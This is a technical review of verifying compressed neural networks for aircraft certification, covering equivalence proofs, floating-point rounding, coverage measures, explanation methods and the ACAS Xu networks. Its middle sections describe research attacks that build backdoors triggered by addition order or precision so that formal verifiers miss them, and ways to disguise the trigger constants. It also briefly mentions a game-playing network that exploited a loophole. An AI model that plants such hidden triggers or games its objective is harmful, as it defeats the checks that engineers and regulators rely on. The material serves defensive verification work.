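Deciding whether two ReLU networks disagree on some input is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method always finds one, or shows that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with network size. Proving that the networks agree is therefore coNP-complete. Earlier work established this for ε-equivalence, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for top-1 equivalence.

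Undecided ReLU units make these proofs difficult. Each can be on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Most combinations never occur, and a good verifier rules out many at once, but in the worst case the work can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units.

Approximation avoids this search but produces wider bounds. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) bounds the difference between an original and a pruned network layer by layer. In simplified form, the bound after each layer is

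new bound = α × old bound + e

where α is the largest total size of the weights entering any unit, and e is the error that pruning adds in that layer. With α at 3 and e at 0.001, the bound after six layers is 0.364. The actual difference may be far smaller, because errors often cancel. If the bound is small enough, engineers can use it to transfer a robustness proof from the pruned network to the original, as long as the proof leaves a margin of twice the bound.

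Other recent methods use the similarity between the networks in different ways. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify the compressed one. These parts remain valid more often after quantisation than after pruning, because quantisation disturbs the on-off pattern of the units less. The method may still be too slow, according to the paper. Teuber and colleagues also mention QEBVerif, a method for quantised networks that can in principle decide every case.

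*SimCert* (2026) tracks both networks together but offers a probabilistic certificate, because worst-case analysis can greatly overestimate the range of possible outputs. Such a certificate can still allow a rare disagreement. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to cases where a polynomial replaces a network's activation function. This type of proof could also help developers who replace a function with an approximation that takes less computation.

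How large a network can be proved depends on the region, the tolerance and how much the weights have changed. As a rough guide, the ReluDiff results suggest that engineers can expect useful proofs for networks with hundreds or a few thousand units, over small regions or with few inputs. ResNet-50, the image classifier in several earlier experiments, applies ReLU about nine million times to each photograph. Proving that its 8-bit version agrees with the original throughout an operational design domain is far beyond what these results demonstrate.

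### Proofs over real numbers and programs in floating point

The proofs above treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the program in the aircraft rounds after almost every operation. A proof about the formula can therefore be wrong about the program. Researchers have demonstrated this mainly with robustness proofs, meaning proofs that a single network gives the same class for every input near an example. Equivalence proofs have the same weakness if they ignore how each network rounds.

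Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images that would contradict the verifier MIPVerify. They trained small image classifiers, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and darkened a test image until MIPVerify could only just certify that no small disturbance would change its class. They then used the verifier to find the image within the permitted disturbance that was closest to being misclassified, and made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to its pixels until rounding error changed the network's answer.

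They tried this on 64 test images with five implementations of convolution from PyTorch, for 320 cases in total. In 82 of them, they found an image that the network misclassified although MIPVerify had certified that no such image existed. The Winograd implementation failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the most reliable one failed in 8.

Jia and Rinard chose images at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so these failures do not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong. CROWN, a verifier that uses looser approximations, certified none of the darkened digit images, so this attack did not fool it. But Jia and Rinard could fool CROWN when they designed the network as well as the input. An engineer who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier therefore cannot rely on loose approximations for protection.

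### Networks that behave differently when deployed

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the true real-number result always lies between them. Paulsen and colleagues did this in ReluDiff. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that these bounds can still exclude the result that a computer produces, because the computer may add the numbers in a different order.

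Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this. One hidden unit adds 512 ones, then adds a number ω and subtracts it again. In 32-bit arithmetic, ω is 2²⁴, which is so large that adding 1 to it has no effect. In the order given, the result is 512. If the computer starts with ω, each 1 is lost and the result is 0. A verifier that follows the first order makes no rounding errors, so it computes exactly 512 and misses the possibility of 0. The researchers connected units of this kind to a backdoor that changes the network's answers.

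The host network recognised handwritten digits with 98.11 percent accuracy, which fell to 0.11 percent when a backdoor was active. One backdoor depended on whether the network used 32-bit or 64-bit precision, and three depended on the order of additions. For one of these, increasing the number of images that a GPU processed at once from 1 to 10 restored accuracy to 98.11 percent, with the same weights and software.

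Szász and colleagues then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN (three configurations), GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. The table shows how many configurations detected each backdoor, and whether it became active in the software and hardware combinations the team tried.

| Backdoor trigger | Detected by | Active in |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | 0 of 10 | The precision it targeted |
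| Order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 | 5 of 8 environments |
| Order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 | 1 of 8 environments |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 environments |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder backdoor to luck, because nothing in the methods guaranteed them. The hardest backdoor never became active, so that row shows a weakness in the verifiers but not a failure in use.

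An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a trigger by accident, because the trigger needs very large numbers that cancel almost exactly. An engineer inspecting the weights might notice these numbers, but Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can disguise an extreme constant by splitting it into moderate factors across several layers.

For these backdoors, a simple accuracy test on the target would be more informative than the proofs, because an active backdoor would make almost every answer wrong. The test would have to use the final processor, number format, libraries and batch size, since changing any of these could switch the backdoor on.

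### Bounding the rounding error

One remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move each result and add that amount to the proof. When a computer adds n products, a standard bound on the error, whatever the order, is approximately

error ≤ n × u × (sum of the sizes of the products)

For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. If 1,000 products have sizes that add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.0006. The bound assumes that no number leaves the range of the format.

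The same formula would expose the trap with 512 ones. The absolute values of its 514 numbers add up to about 33.6 million, so the error could be as large as about 1,028. Since the true answer is 512, a verifier using this bound would have to allow for a result of 0 and could not certify the network by assuming the backdoor was inactive.

Engineers can combine rounding bounds with an equivalence proof. Let f and g be the real-number formulas for the original and compressed networks, and let T and I be the programs that compute them. For any input x,

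|I(x) − T(x)| ≤ |I(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − T(x)|

The outer terms are rounding errors, and the middle term comes from the equivalence proof. If each rounding error is at most 0.0003 and the proof bounds the middle term by 0.002, the programs differ by at most 0.0026. This would satisfy a margin of 0.003, such as the corrected margin for the helicopter weight estimator, at every input in the region and not only on test samples.

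Worst-case rounding bounds overestimate the actual error because individual errors rarely all have the same sign, and the bounds grow with each layer. But a performance margin can leave ample room for this overestimate. For the 32-bit weight estimator, the margin was thousands of times larger than the discrepancy measured in tests.

Tools can automate some of this work. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat matches NASA's research tools to an early draft of EASA's objectives. For the objective on changing a model after training, he lists PRECiSA, which analyses source code to find bounds on floating-point error.

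The analysis has to match the implementation. Jia and Rinard warn that the Winograd method, Fourier transforms or a 16-bit accelerator can invalidate a guarantee calculated for ordinary 32-bit convolution. They say anyone who publishes a verifier should state which implementations its results cover.

### Fixing the order or using integers

If the program always performs its operations in one known order, a verifier can follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval computed by interval analysis then contains the program's result. This approach suits an aircraft better than a cloud service, because the aircraft's developer can choose one processor and keep the software unchanged. The model description would need to specify the order of every addition, and the compiler would have to preserve it.

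It can be difficult to find the order in which existing software adds numbers. *TAO* (2025) describes FPRev, a tool that works out this order from a program's behaviour, and libraries designed to give identical results on different GPUs. These libraries run more slowly and take considerable engineering effort. TAO's own method allows small differences, using both worst-case rounding bounds and thresholds based on measured errors. The measured thresholds help find faults but do not prove that larger rounding errors are impossible.

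Engineers can also write the network as a C program and verify the program directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* argues for this approach because C code contains details that an ONNX file leaves out. The verifier can then check the code's rounding, but it must handle far more detail than a verifier that works with real-number formulas.

In integer arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the result, as long as every total stays in range. Jia and Rinard describe a related method that works on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum of their products must be a multiple of s₀ × s₁. When the calculation error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. For example, steps of 1/16 and 1/256 give a product of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024,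 so rounding would remove an error of up to 0.0001.

A developer still has to specify how the program rescales and rounds each total between layers. Shin found that processors can differ in this step. The developer also has to prove or test separately that the integer version is equivalent to the original network.

### Proofs about the compiler

A proof about the C code does not cover the compiler that turns that code into processor instructions. A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that it preserves the meaning of any program it successfully compiles. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof, developed at the French research institute Inria. It supports several ordinary processor families, including PowerPC, which Valot and colleagues used to run their helicopter networks.

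CompCert's guarantee applies only if the C program has defined behaviour. The C language does not specify what happens when a program reads past the end of an array, for example, so the compiler has no meaning to preserve. Developers therefore have to prove that the network code contains no such errors. This is easier for a fixed network than for most software, because its loops and arrays have fixed sizes.

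CompCert's proof covers every program, so it rules out the kind of compiler error that would add a spike at an untested input, however rarely that error would occur. But the proof applies only to the translation from C, not to the tool that generated the C code. If a code generator swapped two weights, CompCert would preserve the mistake.

In translation validation, a separate checker compares the input and output of each compilation and tries to prove that they have the same meaning. If it cannot, engineers reject the output or investigate. Because they rely only on the checker, they can use a large, unverified compiler. Validating the compilation of one network is a much smaller task than proving the whole compiler correct.

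A checker could have caught the faulty TVM simplification described in the previous section, which gave wrong results only for some values. It would have checked whether the original and simplified expressions were equal for every permitted value, so it could have found a counterexample even if every test had used values for which they agreed.

Floating-point optimisations are harder to validate. If a compiler reorders additions, a checker that requires identical bits will reject the change. A checker that uses real-number algebra will accept it, but engineers must then bound the rounding error separately. For quantisation or pruning, the checker cannot require both versions to have the same meaning, so the developer has to return to equivalence within a tolerance.

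### What remains unproved

In principle, a developer could chain several proofs together. An equivalence proof would show that the compressed model matches the original, a proof about the C code would show that it matches the model description, and a verified compiler would ensure that the processor instructions match the code. The SONNX group's operator proofs could help with the second step. Every step has to use the same definition of the network, including its number formats and order of operations. Otherwise, a fault could go undetected even if each proof is valid.

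The chain would still rest on assumptions about the software and hardware below it. CompCert's main proof ends at assembly language, so it does not cover the assembler and linker, which produce the final executable. The processor may have a design error, start in the wrong rounding mode or suffer a memory fault. Other programs may interfere with shared memory. Many AI accelerators also depend on proprietary compilers and instructions, so outside engineers have little to base a proof on.

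None of these proofs would reveal an error that the exporter introduced into the model description. Engineers therefore still need a back-to-back test against the original model in its training framework, even if every later step has a proof. Verifiers and proof checkers can also contain errors. Szász and colleagues report that an older attack, which exploits numerical errors inside the verifier, succeeded against three of the eight verifiers they tested.

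## Code coverage, neuron coverage and inspection of the model

In conventional avionics software, structural coverage is the usual way to find code that no requirement calls for. Unlike back-to-back tests and equivalence proofs, it doesn't need a second version of the program for comparison, so it could in principle find a fault that the trained and implemented models share.

### Coverage of a few lines of generated code

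A code generator might write one layer of a network in C like this:

```
for (j = 0; j < UNITS; j++) {
    sum = bias[j];
    for (i = 0; i < INPUTS; i++)
        sum = sum + weight[j][i] * input[i];
    if (sum > 0)
        output[j] = sum;
    else
        output[j] = 0;
}
```

The inner loop multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The last few lines apply ReLU.

DO-178C uses three measures of coverage. Statement coverage, which applies from level C upwards, requires the tests to run every statement. Levels B and A also require decision coverage, in which the tests make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if a program sounds an alert when the altitude is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, three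 tests achieve MC/DC: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

In the generated layer, the decision "sum > 0" has a single condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. A layer with many units usually has some positive sums and some negative ones, so one input runs both branches. The loop conditions are true while a loop continues and false when it ends. A single input can therefore satisfy all three measures. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100 percent code coverage.

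The same code can implement the three-unit spike from the first section, with biases of −0.3, −0.3001 and −0.3002 and weights of 1. An input of 0.1 makes all three sums negative, and an input of 0.8 makes them all positive. These two tests achieve full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. The network's final output is 0 in both, so neither reveals the spike between 0.3 and 0.3002.

A programmer who wanted the same behaviour would have to write something like this:

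```
if (x > 0.3 && x < 0.3002)
    y = spike(x);
else
    y = 0;
```

The two tests would never run the line that calls the spike function, so the coverage record would show a gap. In the network, the spike comes from the values of a few constants, and every test uses all of them. Cofer (2023), of Collins Aerospace, concludes in slides that full structural coverage is too easy to reach for a neural network and cannot detect unintended behaviour, missing requirements or insufficient data.

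### What code coverage still finds

Code coverage remains useful for the aircraft software around the weights, which scales the inputs, checks that they are in range, handles errors and passes on the results. This software contains ordinary decisions, and a developer can trace it to ordinary requirements.

Coverage can also reveal a function that someone has added to the generated code. Suppose a tampered code generator inserts a line that changes the output only when the seventh input equals exactly 0.25. Normal tests are unlikely to use that value, so the line would probably never run and would appear as a coverage gap. An attacker could avoid the gap by writing the comparison as arithmetic, such as adding 100 × (input[6] == 0.25) to an output. This statement runs every time, so statement coverage would be complete, and it usually adds 0. A reviewer who traced each line to the model description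 would still find it, because the description contains no such comparison.

Fast numerical routines often contain branches that a particular network never uses. A routine that processes eight numbers at a time needs extra code for arrays whose length is not a multiple of eight. Given an array of 20 numbers, it runs the main loop twice and leaves four numbers to the extra code. If every array in the network has 16 or 32 elements, the extra code never runs. A compiler can create such code from a simple loop. A source-coverage tool will then report 100 percent and miss it. Under DO-178C, developers of level A software should therefore verify any compiled code that they cannot trace to the source.

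DO-178C distinguishes dead code, which is in the program by mistake, from deactivated code, which the developer included on purpose but does not intend to run in this product. The developer must remove dead code but can keep deactivated code if they show that nothing can activate it by accident.

### General interpreters and generated code

The amount of unused code depends largely on how the developer runs the network. A general interpreter reads a model file when it starts and calls a routine for each operation in it. Because it supports many networks, it contains far more operators than any single network needs. If an interpreter has 150 operators averaging 200 lines each and a network uses five of them, about 29,000 lines never run, and the developer must explain or remove them. Building the interpreter with only the five required operators removes most of this unused code, although each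 operator may still contain options that the network doesn't use.

A code generator, such as those Valot and colleagues used for their helicopter networks, writes a program for one network. The program contains only the layers the network needs, so nearly all of it runs on every input, and a reviewer can trace each loop to a node in the model description. An attacker or a corrupted file cannot call an unused operator because the program has none. However, the developer has to verify new code for each new network. With an interpreter, the developer can verify each operator once and reuse that evidence for several networks.

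An interpreter also raises a certification problem, because its model file seems to be what DO-178C calls a parameter data item. These are files, such as configuration tables, that change what software does without changing the program itself. The developer has to verify all behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for the weights of a large network, so they rule out parameter data items for machine-learning models.

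Generated code avoids the category because its weights are constants compiled into the program. The weights and the behaviour are unchanged, so the developer knows no more about what the network does. The reasons to choose generated code are that it is smaller and easier to trace; it does not make the weights easier to verify.

### Unused functions in bought-in models

A model can also have functions that the applicant does not need. Under objective RU-03, EASA asks an applicant who buys a model to analyse its unused functions and prepare to deactivate them. The same objective applies to transfer learning, in which a developer further trains a model from one task to perform another.

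In software, deactivating a function can be as simple as leaving a routine out of the build. A network's functions share most of their weights, so an applicant can usually remove only the last step of an unneeded function. Suppose a bought-in classifier recognises aircraft, drones and birds, and the applicant needs only the first two. Deleting the output for birds can create a new unintended function.

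The classifier turns its scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. For a picture of a bird, suppose the scores are 2 for aircraft, 1 for drone and 3 for bird. The probability of an aircraft is

e² / (e² + e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.24

Without the bird output, it becomes

e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

If the system reports an aircraft whenever this probability exceeds 0.5, it will now report one for this bird. A safer change would be to keep the bird score in the calculation and prevent only the bird label from reaching the rest of the system. Either change alters the item, so the applicant needs to test it again with images of the unwanted class.

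RU-03 depends on a list of functions, which normally comes from the supplier's documentation. An applicant can deactivate bird recognition because the supplier advertised it, but no document will list an accidentally learned response to some unusual pattern. Transfer learning can carry such a response into the new model. As EASA notes, developers generally freeze the early layers during the new training, so those layers keep whatever they learned from the original data.

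### Measures that count neurons

Code coverage does not take the weights into account, so researchers have proposed measures based on the network's units. DeepXplore, the 2017 test generator, introduced neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. With a threshold of 0, an input of 0.8 activates all three units of the spike and gives 100 percent coverage.

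Neuron coverage can work better if the network represents the fault differently, for example with a unit in the next layer that switches on only when the spike rises above half its height. This unit is active only for inputs between 0.30005 and 0.30015, so ordinary tests would leave it uncovered. Low neuron coverage is useful in such cases because engineers can see which units no test has activated and could then look for inputs that activate them.

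High neuron coverage is much less informative, because a few tests can reach it. Suppose a network has 4,096 units and each random input activates each unit with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The chance that a unit stays inactive for ten inputs is 1/1,024, so ten tests leave an average of four units uncovered. Neuron coverage is then about 99.9 percent, which is almost the same as 10,000 tests would give.

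Some stricter measures divide each unit's output range into sections and require a test in every section. The first unit of the spike produces outputs from 0 to 0.7, so with 1,000 sections, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.0007. The unit outputs exactly 0 for every input up to 0.3, so a test at 0.1 covers that section. If outputs of exactly 0 do not count, the test has to lie between 0.3 and 0.3007, and the spike occupies two-sevenths of that interval. Full coverage can still miss the spike, because a random test in that interval has only about a 29 percent chance of hitting it, compared with about 18 percent for 1,000 random tests over the whole input range.

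Other researchers have adapted MC/DC to networks. One version requires pairs of inputs that switch a single unit on or off, along with a chosen unit in the next layer, while every other unit in the first unit's layer stays as it was. Tests that meet this criterion would reveal the spike, because switching on only the first of the three units requires an input between 0.3 and 0.3001. For example, moving from 0.2999 to 0.30008 switches on that unit, and also switches on the one in the next layer because the spike has reached 0.8 of its height.

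Covering pairs of units is difficult at scale, because two neighbouring layers with 1,000 units each form a million pairs. Many pairs may have no suitable inputs, and when a search fails, the tester cannot tell whether none exist or the search was too short. Proving that none exist can be as hard as the equivalence proofs described earlier. Even when a search succeeds, someone has to know the correct output for each input it finds.

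### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Neuron coverage counts as evidence only if test sets with higher coverage find more faults than sets of the same size with lower coverage. The sets have to be the same size because 10,000 images would normally activate more units and find more faults than 100 images, even if coverage itself had no effect on finding faults.

The type of input also matters. Lamarr Institute's *Fuzzy testing for AI systems* describes fuzzers that alter an input at random and keep the change if the network's prediction gets worse or neuron coverage increases. Random noise may activate units that no photograph would, so a fuzzer could raise coverage and find many wrong answers on images that could never occur in flight, without finding more of the faults that matter. A fair comparison would count only failures inside the operational design domain and group those with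 the same cause, so that each fault counts once.

Regulators have not adopted these measures as a replacement for code coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues wrote in 2022 that new methods for problems such as coverage were often in their infancy. In its 2024 lists of completeness checks, EASA asks for coverage of the requirements and the operational design domain but not of the network's units. In the NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), Agogino, Brat and colleagues recommend evidence of how well the data and the model's input space cover the requirements, but they do not say how much is enough. On its web page *explainable ai*, NIST, the US standards institute, recommends testing all relevant combinations of input values. This can miss a narrow fault, as can EASA's pairs of conditions.

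### Inspecting a network directly

Engineers can find the spike without tests by examining the network's formula. The three units switch on at 0.3, 0.3001 and 0.3002, and the output is a straight line between switch-on points, so its highest and lowest values must occur at one of those points or at an end of the input range. Calculating the output at all five points gives 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which reveals the spike and its exact height.

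This works because the network has one input and one small layer. With more inputs, each unit divides the input space along a flat boundary instead of at a point, and the number of pieces grows rapidly. A single layer of 100 ReLU units with 14 inputs can divide the space into about 5 × 10¹⁶ pieces. A large network also has far too many weights for anyone to interpret one by one.

Explanation methods are meant to help people understand the network without examining every piece. EASA treats them as part of development. Under EXP-02, the applicant identifies why engineers, regulators and accident investigators need explanations. The explanations should at least help to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias in the trained or implemented model, and support the claim that there is no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses and documents methods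 that meet these needs.

EASA divides the methods into two groups. Item-level methods describe the network as a whole. For example, an engineer can learn what a unit responds to by searching for the input that activates it most strongly. Output-level methods explain a single answer. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, and a local approximation replaces the network near one input with a simpler formula. EASA calls its list illustrative and expects it to change with further research.

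### What explanations have found

Explanations can reveal learned behaviour that accuracy tests miss. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) is an early demonstration, now mainly of historical interest. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Similarly, an image classifier recognised horses partly from tags that appeared in many of the horse photographs, and a network that played a pinball video game learned to exploit a loophole by nudging the table. Common performance measures did not reveal either behaviour.

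The horse classifier passed its tests because the test images came from the same source as the training images and had the same tags. A runway detector could fail in a similar way if most runway images came from one camera that printed the time in a corner. Its accuracy on the test data would be high, and the implemented model would agree perfectly with the trained model. A saliency map centred on the corner would give engineers a reason to investigate. Because the map only suggests a cause, they would then need to erase the time from the images and check whether the detector's output changed.

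Explanations are less useful for rare faults. At an input of 0.8, small changes in the input do not change the spike network's output, so a slope-based method reports no influence. Inside the spike, the slope is 10,000 and the same method would reveal a problem immediately, but engineers would first have to choose an input there. A search for the input with the highest output has the same difficulty if it follows the slope, because the output is flat everywhere outside the spike. The tags in the horse images were easier to find because they affected many ordinary images.

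Engineers also can't look at millions of saliency maps. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reviews ways to automate part of the search. Some methods generate explanations of the network's answers for a large set of reference images and look for unusual explanations. Others look for unusual representations inside the network. In both cases, an expert often has to decide whether the unusual behaviour is a fault, because it may be a valid response to a rare situation. In a runway detector, for instance, relying on the edge lights instead of the painted markings might be unusual but correct when snow covers the runway.

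Unusual results are therefore a reason to investigate, but their absence is weak evidence that no unintended function exists. Similarly, EASA gives explanations a supporting role because it considers them impractical unless the rest of the learning process has already provided confidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that if developers cannot fully understand a model's internal logic, regulators expect additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

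Explanations also apply only to the version of the network that engineers examined. EASA's wording in EXP-02 covers the "trained and/or inference model", so an applicant could choose to examine only the trained one. When an applicant moves an approved model to a new platform, EASA expects no change to the work under EXP-03. This is reasonable if the model's numerical values barely change. But the earlier experiment with EfficientNet-B0 suggests that the explanations may change if the new platform needs 8-bit arithmetic, so the applicant should repeat them in that case.

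Work aimed specifically at unintended behaviour in aviation is recent. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 conference paper by Späth and Daw, *Towards detecting unintended behaviors in machine learning algorithms*, as work on finding such behaviour before deployment. A 2024 review co-written by Daw lists mitigating unintended behaviour among the open research questions.

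### A network that has to choose an answer

The review *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) includes a case study in which an unintended function could arise from an ordinary network design. The researchers' system, ADIMA, identifies devices connected to an aircraft computer from their electrical properties. Their proof of concept used LEDs of different colours, because each colour has its own relationship between current and voltage.

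ADIMA's classifier gives a probability to each type of device it knows. These probabilities add up to 1, so a known type comes out as most likely even when someone has connected something else by mistake, such as a motor. Tests with LEDs could cover all the code and every unit without revealing this. The safety assessment classifies the failure as catastrophic because treating another device as an LED could cause a fire.

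The researchers therefore added an autoencoder, a second network trained on the known devices to compress each set of measurements into a few numbers and reconstruct the measurements from them. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, ADIMA rejects the device before classifying it. For example, if the measured voltages are 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 and the reconstructed ones are 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1, the mean squared error is about 0.003. If an unknown device gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the autoencoder reconstructs 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9, the error is 2.56. But the autoencoder is also a learned model, and it could reconstruct an unfamiliar device's measurements well enough for ADIMA to accept the device.

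Luettig and colleagues assessed ADIMA using EASA's concept paper and the Overarching Properties. They met key EASA objectives but found that many others did not apply, because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people. Arguing for the Overarching Properties helped them find several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a safety argument. Writing an argument can expose a problem such as the unknown device because engineers have to state their assumptions, including that the network can recognise every connected device.

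### Meeting DO-178C at low criticality

Some networks can meet DO-178C, the existing software standard, without any new way to detect unintended functions, because the standard requires much less at level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. Dmitriev and colleagues examined every objective that applies at this level and concluded that a developer could satisfy them all for a network that stops learning before it enters service.

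One approach moves training out of the software process. Engineers write requirements for the function and train the network as part of designing the wider system. They then give the trained model to the software team, which treats the model's arithmetic as low-level requirements, the detailed instructions from which programmers write code. Existing guidance on model-based development allows a similar arrangement.

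The table shows how this deals with the main difficulties at level D.

| DO-178C topic | Difficulty for a network | Position at level D |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Training does not produce them | Engineers write them before training |
| Low-level requirements | Nobody can trace individual weights to functions | No objective applies |
| Tests of high-level requirements | None in principle | Ordinary requirements-based tests |
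| Structural coverage | Easy to achieve but uninformative | No objective applies |
| Parameter data items | Nobody can verify all the behaviour that the weights produce | The developer does not use them for the model |

The approach therefore succeeds because level D omits the objectives that a network cannot usefully meet. It does not show that the network has no unintended functions, but DO-178C does not require a structural search for them in conventional level D software either. At level C, the objectives for low-level requirements apply and the traceability problem returns. Statement coverage is also mandatory, but a network's code can satisfy it with a single input. Dmitriev and colleagues say that developers need additional activities to detect unintended functions when structural coverage is not representative.

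Collins Aerospace has taken a level D network through the first stage of approval in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the company's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operational design domain, details of the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA agreed how this evidence could satisfy the regulations and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper.

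This function is an unusually favourable case. The pilot can reject a poor suggestion, and the original algorithm can supply the correct answer for any test input. Engineers could therefore compare the network with the algorithm on millions of inputs, which could reveal learned faults as well as implementation errors. A network that recognises runways has no such reference, because no existing algorithm gives the right answer for every image.

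Christensen and colleagues report that a few applications, including one that classifies runway signs, have proved compatible with conventional assurance up to level C, one level above D. Above level C, they consider standard verification methods insufficient and say developers need methods designed for AI.

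## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks as a worked case

ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of possible encounters and stored the results in lookup tables. The tables are too big for current aircraft computers, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in less memory. Engineers can check a network's advice against the tables for every encounter they contain, so they can count its errors on those encounters instead of estimating them.

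### What the tables contain

The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa, which gives pilots vertical advice, and ACAS Xu, which adds turns for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu represents an encounter by the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the two speeds, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It also uses its own previous advisory. Once a second, it selects the best-scoring of five options: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

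The designers calculated the scores with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next situation after each action. A program uses this model to find the action with the best expected result in every situation. No engineer chose the individual scores, so the table may contain advice that nobody intended. Comparing a network with the table cannot reveal such advice, just as comparing a trained model with its implementation cannot reveal a learned fault.

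Christensen and colleagues report that the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. The horizontal table still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, and a computer would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory to use it. Recent flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 megabytes of memory.

The most widely studied compressed version divides the table among 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes each network as having five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and five outputs. A network of this shape has 13,305 weights and biases. At 32 bits per value, all 45 networks fit into 2.4 megabytes, which matches the size given in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021).

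The networks do not behave exactly like the table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) lists earlier alerts among the networks' advantages. If the table is the specification, an alert earlier than the table's is an unintended function, even if it makes a collision less likely.

### Checking safety properties

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented Reluplex, one of the first tools that could prove statements about networks of this size. Reluplex treats each ReLU unit as a constraint that links its input and output, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only where it has to. They used it to check ten safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

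One of these, property 2, requires that "clear of conflict" not receive the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that 34 networks violate this property, more than violate any other, and repairs all of them. Each of the 34 would advise a turn in at least one such encounter. The count does not show how often a network would do this, because a single case is enough to violate the property.

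Ten properties leave most of a network's behaviour unchecked. A network could satisfy all ten and still advise a left turn where the table advises a right turn. However, an engineer can also check the properties on the table itself, where a violation would reveal a fault that comparing the network with the table would miss.

Christensen and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared networks directly with the tables, using reachability analysis. This method calculates which outputs a network can produce from a whole region of inputs, so an engineer can check whether any possible advisory differs from the table's. Christensen and colleagues also describe a later evaluation, which found no tool that could both settle every case and handle large problems.

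Two aircraft may still collide even if the network agrees completely with the table at one moment, because each advisory changes the conditions for the next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the advisories and the aircraft's motion together, by rounding the aircraft's states to a grid and working backwards from collisions. It concludes that the compressed prototype is unsafe, although it assumes perfect sensors, instant responses and an intruder that flies straight. To show that compression caused the danger, an engineer would have to run the same analysis on the original table.

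### Falling back to the table

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) combine the networks with a small part of the table. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are table entries. For each box, a verifier checks that the network can produce only advisories that the table gives for that box. If the check fails or is inconclusive, they store the box's table entries. In flight, a small program uses the stored entries if the current encounter falls in one of those boxes, and the network otherwise.

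Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these networks. Beyond 10,000 feet, about 95 percent of the table's advice is "clear of conflict", so a program that never advised a turn would be right about 95 percent of the time there. Below 5,000 feet, only 15 percent is "clear of conflict", and the networks agree with the table less often. One reason is that the table's scores jump sharply at short distances, which networks of this size have difficulty reproducing.

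In 87 percent of boxes, all the corners have the same advisory, and the box check allows the network to give only that advisory throughout the box. The check is looser where the corners differ. If one corner has "weak left" and another has "clear of conflict", the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box.

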